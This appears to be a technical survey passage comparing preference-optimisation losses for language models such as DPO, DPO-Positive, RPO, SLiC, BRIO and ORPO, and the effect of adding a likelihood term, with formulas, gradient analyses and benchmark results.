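$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,(g - g_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda \beta \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues set the coefficient λ to whole numbers from 5 to 500.

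APO-zero goes further by treating the two responses separately. Its loss, from the section on length normalisation, is σ(r⁻) − σ(r⁺), where r⁺ and r⁻ are here the scaled log-ratios summed over tokens. The table gives both losses for the same four policies, with β = 0.1 and λ = 5.

| Policy | DPO | DPO-Positive | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | 0.474 | 0.474 | −0.124 |
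| Both down | 0.474 | 4.511 | −0.087 |
| Both up | 0.474 | 0.474 | −0.109 |

DPO-Positive assigns a much higher loss when the probabilities of both responses fall than it does at the starting point. Unlike cross-entropy, its penalty does not distinguish the second row from the last, because it is zero once the chosen response is at or above its reference probability. The penalty therefore guards against the chosen response losing probability without pushing the policy towards certainty on that response.

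DPO-Positive still permits displacement if the rejected response falls far enough. For every unit that the chosen log-probability drops below the reference model's, the loss stays constant if the rejected one drops by 1 + λ units. In the "both down" row, the chosen response has lost 10, so the loss returns to its starting value once the rejected response has lost 60. Cho and colleagues object more generally that the loss can still reach its minimum if the rejected response's probability falls to zero while the chosen one's stays above zero, however small it is.

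They add that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen response's probability is close to zero. They base this on contour maps in which the reference model gives the two responses probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Real responses have log-probabilities of −60 or lower, which can easily change by 10 during training. The table shows that the penalty is large at that scale.

APO-zero gives the second row a lower loss than the last, because its loss falls both when the chosen response becomes more likely and when the rejected one becomes less likely. Making the rejected response less likely can reduce the loss by at most 0.5, since σ(r⁻) starts at 0.5 and cannot go below zero. But at r⁺ = −5, the gradient with respect to r⁺ is only about 3% of its initial size, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the chosen response's log-probability is constant.

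### The likelihood term as a safeguard against over-optimisation

Adding SFT to preference training looks like a practical patch, but Liu, Lu and colleagues derive it from a general principle. A finite set of comparisons is compatible with many reward functions, which can disagree about responses that the data do not cover. A policy trained to maximise one of them may settle on a response whose estimated reward is high only by accident. To guard against this, they look for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward function:

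$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r} \Big\{ \eta \big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r) \Big\}$$

Here L_data is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward function on the training pairs, and η sets the strength of the adversary. The minimisation can assign a low reward to a response that the training pairs don't cover without fitting those pairs much worse, so a policy that relies on such responses does badly. The second expectation is the average reward of a *baseline*, a distribution of responses chosen in advance. The objective needs a baseline because preference data only provide information about differences in reward.

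The derivation then swaps the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward function, the best policy is the one from DPO's derivation, and the largest value of the expected reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z(x). Writing the reward in terms of that policy makes Z(x) cancel:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] + \beta \log Z(x) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

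The reference model's part is constant, so the objective reduces to the DPO loss plus a likelihood term on the baseline's responses, with weight w = ηβ. If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, this is DPO with SFT on the chosen response. Changing β cannot replace the likelihood term, because in DPO β only scales the gradient from each pair, while the likelihood term also changes the gradient's direction.

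The guarantee assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is bounded and belongs to the class of functions considered. The data must cover the responses of whichever policy the trained one is meant to match, but need not cover bad responses. The swap also requires a compact class of reward functions on which the objective behaves like a convex function, as it does for linear reward models. Under these assumptions, the trained policy's true reward falls short of the covered policy's by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs.

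These conditions explain the reversed three-response example, where the data do not cover the best response and the theory therefore does not guarantee finding it. For neural networks, the guarantee is more useful as a rationale than as a bound. It applies to the exact optimum, which training may not reach, and one part of the bound includes the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 5, this factor is about 22,000.

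The theory is also little help in choosing the weight. In the theorem, η and β both shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs, so w shrinks as 1/N. Liu, Lu and colleagues instead chose η = 0.005 for their experiments by comparing results on held-out data. With β = 0.1, that would make w = 0.0005.

The method is called Regularized Preference Optimization, or RPO. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 report, also from 2024, uses the same abbreviation for Reward-aware Preference Optimization, which trains the policy's gap to match a difference in reward-model scores.

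### Penalising the reference model's own answer

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds the reference model's greedy answer to each pair as a third response and lowers its probability. The greedy answer takes the most probable token at every step. Sun argues that it can reveal tendencies that the policy will keep unless training corrects them.

The penalty applies only while the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. In the best-performing version, it is

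$$\lambda \max(0,\; b - a)\cdot\left(-\frac{2}{\beta_p}\right) \log \sigma\left(-\beta_p\, \frac{\log \pi(y_g \mid x)}{|y_g|} - \gamma_p\right)$$

where y_g is the greedy answer, and β_p and γ_p are a scale and a margin. Training treats the factor max(0, b − a) as a constant, so the policy cannot reduce the penalty by changing that factor. For the pair above, the factor starts at 10 and drops to zero once the chosen response becomes the more probable one.

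This is nearly the reverse of a likelihood term, which raises the probability of a text that someone has judged good. No one has judged the greedy answer, which may be bland or wrong but may also be close to the best response the model can give, especially when the preference pairs were sampled from that model. Sun calls this an open question and suggests tests on reasoning, factuality and safety.

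The factor also depends on length, because a and b are plain sums. With A as the chosen response and C as the rejected one, the factor is 30, mostly because A has twice as many tokens. Pairs with a long chosen response therefore tend to produce the largest penalties. This may be one reason the trained models write longer answers than the DPO models, by 8% on Llama 3 8B and 4% on Gemma 2 9B.

On AlpacaEval 2, the new method's length-controlled win rate was 46.4% on Llama, compared with 41.8% for DPO and 44.0% for SimPO. On Gemma, it was 78.2%, compared with 66.9% for DPO and 74.9% for the best competing method. Sun selected the settings by their scores on this benchmark, which favours the new method. On Llama, the fifth-best setting in the search scored 43.5%, below SimPO. The results make the idea worth testing elsewhere, but they do not show that a greedy answer is generally bad.

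Sun abbreviates the method as DPOP, also the usual abbreviation for Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive. DPO-Positive penalises a drop in the chosen response's likelihood, while Sun's method penalises a response outside the pair, so readers need to check which one a "DPOP" result refers to.

### The weight and its units

A likelihood term can be a sum over tokens or an average, and the sum is larger by a factor equal to the response's length. Candidate A has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −48, so its likelihood term is 48 as a sum and 1.2 as an average. The ranking loss on the three candidates is 0.9 with α = 1 and no margin. With weight 1, the likelihood term makes up 98% of the total loss if summed and 57% if averaged.

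The gradients matter more than the size of the loss. The ranking loss gives a gradient of magnitude 1/40, or 0.025, on the log-probability of each of A's tokens. The summed likelihood term gives a gradient of magnitude 1, 40 times as large, while the averaged term gives 0.025, the same as the ranking loss.

RRHF's published formula adds a summed likelihood term to a ranking loss on per-token scores, with a weight of 1 on each. Yuan and colleagues report that ranking weights of 10 and 100 did worse in preliminary tests. At a weight of 100, the ranking push on A's tokens would have been only 2.5 times as strong as the likelihood push if the likelihood term was summed, but 100 times as strong if it was averaged.

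The distinction is easy to miss in code. Yuan and colleagues built RRHF by adding about 30 lines to an SFT program, and SFT programs commonly average the loss over tokens. Anyone reproducing the method should check whether the program averages the loss before copying the weight.

In the d-PM loss, Wang and colleagues use λ for both the target margin and the weight of the token-averaged likelihood term, though the method doesn't require the two to be equal. Someone who read the formula literally and used BRIO's margin of 0.001 would also set the likelihood weight to 0.001, and the term would have almost no effect.

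In the final SLiC runs, Zhao and colleagues fixed the product of the regularisation weight and the learning rate at 0.00001 and tuned only the learning rate. The weight was 1 on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, where the learning rate was 0.00001, and 10 on SAMSum, where it was 0.000001. Under plain gradient descent, fixing the product keeps the regularising part of each step the same size, so tuning the learning rate changes only the ranking part.

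Even with the units settled, too large a weight can undo the ranking. The two responses in the previous section have gradients with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. DPO scales its gradient by βσ, where σ is the sigmoid factor, so the scale starts at 0.05 for β = 0.1. The table shows how the log-probabilities change per unit of step size when a summed likelihood term is added.

| w | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
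|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| 0.02 | +0.03 | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| 0.1 | +0.35 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 0.2 | +0.75 | +0.80 | −0.05 |

Giving the likelihood term a weight of 0.02 raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. A weight of 0.1 raises both likelihoods, because the two responses are similar. At 0.2, the rejected response's likelihood rises more than the chosen one's, so the gap between them shrinks.

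The safe range also moves during training. DPO's push fades as the gap widens, but the weight on the likelihood term stays fixed. Once the push falls to a tenth of its initial strength, even w = 0.02 narrows the gap. If the gradients stayed the same, the gap would settle where the two effects balance, about 26 above the reference gap. The likelihood term can therefore limit the gap even though its formula does not contain the rejected response.

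Cho and colleagues raise a similar concern, observing that with the common settings β = 0.1 and w = 1, the likelihood term pushes the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and that its dominance grows during training. This holds if the log-likelihood is summed over tokens. If it is averaged over a 200-token response, the weight per token is 0.005, so DPO's initial push of 0.05 is ten times as strong.

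Their contour maps for weights from 0.01 to 10 show the intended behaviour only at w = 1. The maps again use responses with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, so the best weight does not carry over to responses of several hundred tokens.

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes DPO with β = 0.1 and a likelihood term on the chosen response with a coefficient of 0.2. It cites a recipe by Pang and colleagues for reasoning tasks, which divides the likelihood term by the response's length. If Llama 3's term is also divided by length, it gives each token of a 200-token response a weight of 0.001, and DPO's initial weight of 0.05 is 50 times as large. If the term is a sum over tokens, it gives each token a weight of 0.2, four times DPO's initial weight.

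## Measured effects of the likelihood term

Training the same model with and without a likelihood term measures the term's effect directly. BRIO and SLiC, the two summarisation methods from 2022, both report this comparison, but their results are very different.

### BRIO and SLiC

BRIO fixes the weight of the likelihood term at 1 and varies the weight γ of the ranking loss, so raising γ has the same effect as lowering w, which equals 1/γ. Liu and colleagues trained BART on CNN/DailyMail with a range of values for γ. Their results include ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap of word pairs with the gold summary.

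| Ranking weight γ | Equivalent w | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original BART) | – | 44.29 | 21.17 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 45.08 | 21.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 46.01 | 22.22 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 47.22 | 23.31 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 47.78 | 23.55 |
| 1000 | 0.001 | 46.83 | 22.17 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 both rise until the ranking loss has 100 times the weight of the likelihood term, then fall. Raising the ratio from 100 to 1000 lowers ROUGE-2 by 1.38 points and ROUGE-1 by only 0.95, although ROUGE-2 starts lower. ROUGE-2 measures matching word pairs, which depend on the choice of each next word. The likelihood term trains that choice, so the larger drop in ROUGE-2 may mean the model was starting to lose fluency.

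If the code sums the likelihood term over tokens, then even with a ranking weight of γ = 100 and α = 2, one violated pair gives each candidate token a gradient only about 3% as large as the one the likelihood term gives a gold token. The worst of 16 candidates can be in 15 violated pairs, which raises the ratio to 0.48 at γ = 100 and 4.8 at γ = 1000. The scores fall at about the weight where the ranking loss overtakes the likelihood term. This isn't a general rule, since BRIO also uses a weight of 100 on XSum, where the ranking gradient is far stronger.

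Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the ranking loss alone. It scored 47.28 on ROUGE-1, but this number doesn't belong in the table, because the model only chose among summaries that the original BART had written. According to Liu and colleagues, it could no longer generate summaries. This is plausible, because the ranking loss compares 16 finished summaries, whereas writing one requires a sensible probability for every possible next token, including the many that appear in none of the 16.

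The likelihood term matters much less in SLiC. Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of their 500-million-parameter model, trained with no regulariser, with cross-entropy on the gold summary, or with a KL divergence from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The table gives ROUGE-1 for each dataset, and its last column gives the average gain over the SFT model across three ROUGE measures.

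| Regulariser | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Reddit posts | SAMSum | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 44.74 | 47.23 | 26.84 | 53.67 | – |
| None | 46.54 | 47.51 | 30.73 | 55.07 | 3.48% |
| Cross-entropy | 46.73 | 48.11 | 29.96 | 55.19 | 4.06% |
| KL divergence | 46.80 | 47.96 | 30.73 | 54.87 | 4.09% |

Without the likelihood term, the ranking loss achieves about six sevenths of the full gain, and the model still writes good summaries. On Reddit posts, training with a cross-entropy regulariser gave worse results than using no regulariser.

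The Reddit scores appear to contain a copying error, because the rows for no regulariser and for KL divergence match to two decimals on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. On the other three datasets, the gains are 2.4% without a regulariser, 3.3% with cross-entropy and 3.1% with KL divergence. With Reddit excluded, the term looks somewhat more useful, but still far from essential.

Checkpoint selection probably explains part of the difference between the two methods. SLiC's checkpoints are selected on validation data, so a run that starts to produce worse summaries is stopped before they get much worse. Selecting by perplexity instead of ROUGE added more to the average gain than either regulariser did. Perplexity measures how probable the gold text is, which is also what the likelihood term protects, so stopping at the right time can partly replace the term. Liu and colleagues used their ranking-only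 model as a judge. If they also chose its checkpoint by how well it ranked, nothing would have prevented its writing from getting worse.

SLiC and BRIO also differ in how strongly they enforce the ranking. SLiC uses a random sample of pairs and a constant margin, while BRIO uses every pair and a wider margin for candidates further apart in rank. SLiC's ranking loss can therefore reach zero sooner and stop changing the model. Training with both methods for the same number of steps, without choosing a checkpoint, would show how much each factor matters.

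### Refusals and reasoning

Displacement is a greater risk in mathematics than in summarisation, because fewer responses are correct. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang et al., 2024) reports that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions both fell during DPO training, and adds a likelihood term on the chosen solution.

In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding a likelihood term and filtering by CHES score each prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

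This may be because in some pairs both sampled responses complied with an unsafe request. One of them still became the chosen response, and the likelihood term trained the policy to imitate it. The filter removed most of these pairs.

Filtering discarded 95% of an already small dataset, whereas the likelihood term keeps every pair and needs no similarity score. When the chosen responses in a dataset are reliably good, Razin and colleagues' result gives little reason to prefer the filter.

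### A detailed study with the term in place

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026), an independent researcher, tracked the abilities of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, throughout preference training. The training combined length-normalised DPO (β = 0.5) with a likelihood term on the chosen response (w = 0.5). Both terms are averaged per token, so their strengths are directly comparable. At the start, the likelihood term pushes each chosen token twice as hard as DPO does. By the time a pair's scaled gap reaches 7, DPO's push has faded and the likelihood term is about 1,100 times as strong.

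The training used LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices, which here had 0.034% as many parameters as the model. The preference data concerned US company filings. Of the 549 training pairs, 378 paired a detailed answer of about 200 words with a shortened version that left out the numbers and dates. The other 171 paired a correct software tool call with the same call under the wrong tool name.

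Yuan tested three tasks with 160 items each. In the extraction task, the model had to return a company's stock ticker, a section and a date from a passage. In the tool-call task, it had to write a structured call with the right tool and arguments. In the routing task, it had to answer with one of five fixed labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE. Only the tool-call task resembled any of the preference pairs.

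Yuan used equivalence tests to check whether each ability had stayed the same, because these tests require positive evidence that any change is small. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, since it may miss a change when there are too few data. A task passed only if the change was within 5 points of zero in at least seven of the eight training runs, which differed only in their random seed, and two 90% confidence intervals for the change, one across runs and one across test items, also lay within that range.

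| Task | Before | After | Change | Interval across items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Equivalent |
| Tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Equivalence not shown |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

The tool-call task narrowly failed. Across the eight runs, 45 of its answers turned from right to wrong, and 35 of those were correct calls except for a wrong stock ticker. The routing result was far outside the limits in every run.

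The average log-probability per token of the chosen responses ended 0.05 above its value under the SFT model. For the rejected responses it fell by 14.2, which made a typical rejected token more than a million times less probable. At every checkpoint, this fall accounted for at least 96% of the gap between the two. The average gap was almost as large on held-out pairs as on training pairs, so the model had not merely memorised its training data.

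The model lost almost a third of its routing accuracy, even though training succeeded by the usual measure of likelihood displacement. The probability of the chosen responses is a poor measure of performance on tasks outside the preference pairs, and the likelihood term protects only the text the designer applies it to.

The average log-probability per token of the gold answers to the test questions fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing. A typical gold token was therefore about 86%, 35% and 23% as probable as before, respectively.

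These falls in probability rank the tasks in the same order as the losses in accuracy, but the two kinds of loss aren't proportional. Gold tokens lost nearly as much probability on tool calls as on routing, while accuracy fell only about a ninth as much on tool calls. The model always wrote the most probable next token, so a correct token could lose a lot of probability without changing the answer, as long as it remained the most probable. For extraction, Yuan also measured the probability of well-formed answers with the wrong section or ticker. In every run these lost more probability than the correct answer, so the correct answer's lead over them grew even as its own probability fell.

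The damage to routing did not keep growing with the gap. The table shows the average over eight runs at five points during training.

| Scaled gap | Accuracy | No valid label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.73 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

At a gap of about 3, the model often output made-up labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Later it output fewer made-up labels, but more often gave the wrong one of the five valid labels. Accuracy had already dropped by 8.6 points at the first checkpoint, after 20 of 180 training steps. Yuan notes that some of this early drop may come from starting at the full learning rate.

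The size of the gap also depended on whether Yuan measured it with the frozen model compressed. The gap was about 7 at the end of training, when the model was compressed to four bits per parameter, and about 3 with the same trained matrices on the uncompressed model. The falls in gold probability come from the uncompressed model and the accuracies from the compressed one, which is another reason not to expect their sizes to match.

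An exact-match scoring rule nearly made a change in answer format look like forgetting. Midway through training, the model began to write "1" where the gold answer had "Item 1". Extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching and 98.8% when the scorer accepted both forms. Yuan noticed the problem in a pilot and fixed the scoring rule before the main runs.

Fixing the rules in advance makes these results more credible, but Yuan wrote the plan after seeing pilot results for two of the eight seeds, and no outside party recorded its date. Without those two seeds, the changes are −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50 points, so the findings do not depend on them.

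The greater weakness is that every run included the likelihood term. Without a run at w = 0, we cannot tell whether the term kept the chosen responses stable, or whether routing would have suffered more without it. The term might have contributed to the damage to routing. The routing task requires a single label, but most of the chosen responses were long, and the likelihood term trains the model to write them regardless of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Yuan lists the term's gradient among the possible causes. A run with the likelihood term and no ranking loss would test this.

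Yuan suggests that tasks suffer more when their answer format is further from the style of the preference data. The order of the three tasks fits this idea, but three tasks are too few to establish it. At least 81 of the 160 extraction items concerned a company and section that appeared in the preference data, so familiar content may have reduced the harm to that task. The study tested one small model, trained with LoRA on artificial pairs that are easy to tell apart, and no one has repeated it independently.

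### Rebalancing the two gradients

A likelihood term protects the chosen response by adding a constant upward push on its likelihood. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the balance between the pushes already in the preference loss.

They start from the gradients u and v of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Most pairwise losses move the parameters in a direction d⁺u − d⁻v, and differ only in the two weights. DPO uses equal weights, and a likelihood term adds w to d⁺. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients and is positive, a small step keeps the chosen response from falling and the rejected one from rising exactly when

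$$\rho\,\frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|} \;\le\; \frac{d^+}{d^-} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|}$$

Both responses lose probability below this range, which Chen and colleagues call the *disentanglement band*, and both gain probability above it. The band narrows as the gradients become more alike.

For the pair with ‖u‖² = 4, ‖v‖² = 9 and ⟨u, v⟩ = 5, the cosine is 0.83 and the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so the chosen response lost probability in that example. With β = 0.1, DPO's initial weight is 0.05 on each side, and a likelihood term brings the ratio into the band only if w is between 0.0125 and 0.04. Once DPO's weight has fallen to a tenth of its initial value, w must be between 0.00125 and 0.004, so no fixed w keeps the ratio in the band throughout.

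The new method, *reward calibration*, sets the ratio to the centre of the band, ‖v‖/‖u‖, which is 1.5 here. It multiplies DPO's push on the chosen response by 1.22 and its push on the rejected response by 0.82. Per unit of step size, the chosen log-probability then rises by 0.04 instead of falling by 0.05, and the rejected log-probability falls by 0.06 instead of 0.20. The gap between them grows by 0.10, compared with 0.15 under DPO.

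Calibration changes the gradients but not the value of the loss. It adds no likelihood term and needs no gold response, and both pushes still weaken as the gap widens. To save time, Chen and colleagues estimate the sizes of u and v from the parameters nearest the model's output and smooth the estimates over training steps. Training Mistral 7B took about 3% longer on average with calibration.

The band describes a small step on a single pair. In training, updates from other pairs also change the two probabilities, so calibration cannot guarantee that the chosen response never loses probability. In the experiments, calibration often kept the chosen response's probability more stable while the rejected one's fell, though with CPO on Mistral both still fell for short periods.

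Chen and colleagues trained three models on the UltraFeedback dataset and averaged each model's scores on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using four benchmarks for Pythia and six for the other two models. The last column gives CPO without calibration, because CPO includes a likelihood term.

| Model | DPO | DPO, calibrated | SimPO | SimPO, calibrated | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
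| Pythia 2.8B | 26.91 | 28.77 | 26.54 | 28.84 | 29.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.26 | 36.44 | 36.36 | 36.37 | 35.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.80 | 45.28 | 45.52 | 45.78 | 45.30 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral is almost certainly not typical. It comes from a run of one pass through the data. After two passes, DPO scored 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it. The low score in the one-pass run also looks like a technical failure. On three of the six benchmarks, its scores match those of a different method, DDRO, to two decimals. The DDRO run scored zero on both mathematics tests, though DPO's mathematics scores were normal. Two methods would be unlikely to agree so exactly unless both runs had failed in the same way.

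Without that result, the effect is modest. The gains on Qwen are below half a point, and SimPO's score on Mistral is unchanged. The baseline for Mistral was 36.13, so preference training itself barely affected these benchmarks, and there was little for calibration to repair.

The gains on Pythia are larger, about 2 points for both DPO and SimPO. DPO's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 34.0 to 37.1, but each score has a standard error of about 1.4. Calibrated DPO also beat the uncalibrated version in open-ended writing, with a length-controlled win rate of 70.6% on AlpacaEval 2. This is the clearest evidence for the method, though it comes from an old and weak model.

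The CPO results complicate the argument for keeping the ratio inside the band. On Pythia, CPO's likelihood term pushed the ratio to the top of the band or beyond, so both responses became more probable. Uncalibrated CPO still scored higher on average than calibrated DPO or SimPO, and calibrating it added only 0.36 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing the rejected response while preserving the chosen one is not always best.

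### The three kinds of forgetting

The summarisation ablations give evidence mainly about the likelihood of gold responses, but the evidence is indirect because they measure the quality of generated summaries. Their likelihood terms keep gold text likely under the model, and BRIO's ranking-only model shows that summaries can be much worse without such a term.

Razin and colleagues' comparison shows that a likelihood term can prevent a harmful change in behaviour that comes with displacement, at least when most of the chosen responses are worth imitating. Pang and colleagues address the same kind of forgetting in mathematics. Chen and colleagues measured the probability of the chosen responses directly, and their benchmarks also test abilities that the preference data did not target. They found a clear effect on the probabilities and a much smaller one on the abilities.

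In Yuan's study, the probability of the chosen responses stayed stable, the probability of the gold answers fell somewhat, and routing, which the preference data did not cover, got much worse. A stable log-probability for the chosen responses is therefore no evidence that a model has kept its other abilities, which need separate tests.

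## Comparisons that vary one component at a time

Most of the gains described so far come from papers that introduced the winning loss. Comparisons that give every loss the same data, the same starting model and a similar amount of tuning show smaller differences, and sometimes a different ranking.

### Why a new loss tends to win in its own paper

Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's scale β and constant γ are hard to set, so beating a poorly tuned SimPO is weak evidence for a new loss.

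Losses trained with identical settings may not be equally well tuned. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a new loss, HyPO, against DPO on Llama 3 8B, with β = 0.01 and the same learning rate for both. These settings come from an earlier DPO recipe and may suit one loss better than the other. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses on a model of the same size, the best β ranged from 0.0003 to 1. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searches settings separately for each method, trying seven values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO, and then tunes the learning rate for the best two settings.

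Small samples also weaken these comparisons. Khorasani and colleagues compared DPO with a fixed margin to plain DPO on a 1-billion-parameter model, using 224 prompts and a single seed. The version with the margin had a win rate of 52.2%, with a 95% interval from 45.8% to 58.7%. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports typical standard errors of 1 to 2 points for its benchmark scores. If the errors are independent, two models must differ by about 3 to 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

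Judges that favour long answers give an advantage to any loss that makes a model more verbose. Even with length control, results depend on the benchmark. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared variants on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the variants' strengths differed between benchmarks and between base and instruction-tuned models.

### A separate SFT stage and a tuned scale

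Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days to compare eight losses under the same conditions. Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage. The researchers moved SFT into a separate stage and tested both losses with and without their likelihood term. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

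| Starting model | Likelihood term | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT | Yes | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| SFT | No | 24.1% | 16.4% |

When training started from an SFT model, dropping the likelihood term raised ORPO's score by almost 11 points, matching DPO's 23.4%. This is strong evidence against a heavy likelihood term after SFT, but it doesn't rule out a light one. The weight λ on the ranking part of the one-stage losses worked best at 1, the largest value searched, so the search did not cover relatively weaker likelihood terms. At λ = 1, if the two responses have equal odds and the average token probability is 0.4, the gradient on the chosen response's average log-probability has a magnitude of 0.83 from the ranking part and 1 from the likelihood term.

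Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the term is redundant because ORPO's ranking part already contains one:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p^{+}}{1-p^{+}} - \log \frac{p^{-}}{1-p^{-}}\right) = -\log p^{+} - \log(1-p^{-}) + \log\big(p^{+}(1-p^{-}) + p^{-}(1-p^{+})\big)$$

The first term on the right is a likelihood term, but when both probabilities are small, the last term largely cancels its protection against both falling together. The separate SFT stage therefore better explains why ORPO can do without the extra term.

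That stage needs little data. With 10% of a set of about 208,000 chats, the losses reached at least 95% of their full-set score.

Adding a tuned scale β to ORPO and ASFT, which originally had none, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. A paper that used ASFT without a tuned scale as its baseline could have reported a large improvement from almost any new loss.

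### Pairwise and pointwise losses

With SFT and β settled, the eight losses still differ in two ways. Each uses scores that are either log-ratios to a reference model or based on the policy's own probabilities. Each is also either *pairwise*, depending on the gap between two responses, or *pointwise*, with a separate target for each response. The pointwise losses include APO-zero, ASFT and two relatives of DPO, NCA and Cal-DPO. The table gives each method's best result from its own search.

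| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% |
| APO-zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
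| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% |

On the 8B model, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. If the distinction made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 70 times (p = 0.014), because there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight methods rank highest. On the 3B model, the losses scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight had win rates between 90% and 93%, and ASFT had 87%.

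The four pairwise losses score within 1.5 points of one another on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8. By contrast, *SimPO* had placed IPO 3 to 7 points below DPO. IPO's best setting here was 0.001, which puts its target 500 above the reference gap, whereas a setting of 0.1 would put it only 5 above. Poor tuning may well explain IPO's earlier poor reputation.

Pairwise losses did not always perform equally well. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO scored 15.9%. This gap is larger than the average gap between pairwise and pointwise losses on Llama 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO scored higher than SimPO, 24.5% to 23.1%.

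The study can't separate the effect of length normalisation from the effect of removing the reference model. SimPO, ORPO and ASFT all divide by length and use no reference model, while the other five use a reference model and don't divide by length.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, where a program can check the answers instead of a judge. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 24.0% across six benchmarks after SFT, 30.8% to 31.0% with the pointwise losses and 31.5% to 32.8% with the pairwise losses. At 7 billion parameters, the two groups of losses scored about the same.

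Two comparisons kept the score fixed and changed only the loss, which makes them the cleanest tests of pairwise against pointwise losses. The pairwise loss did better in both. With the score from AlphaPO, which applies a power function to the average token probability, the 14B model reached 31.6% with a pairwise loss and 29.2% with a pointwise one. With a score based on the inverse ratio of policy to reference probability, it reached 28.4% with the pairwise loss and 27.5% with the pointwise one.

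The same figures weaken the study's other main conclusion, that the type of score is secondary. Replacing DPO's log-ratio with the inverse ratio lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, while switching from a pairwise to a pointwise loss lowered it by 0.9 and 2.4 points in the two tests. The conclusion holds for log-ratios and odds, which gave similar results, but not for every score.

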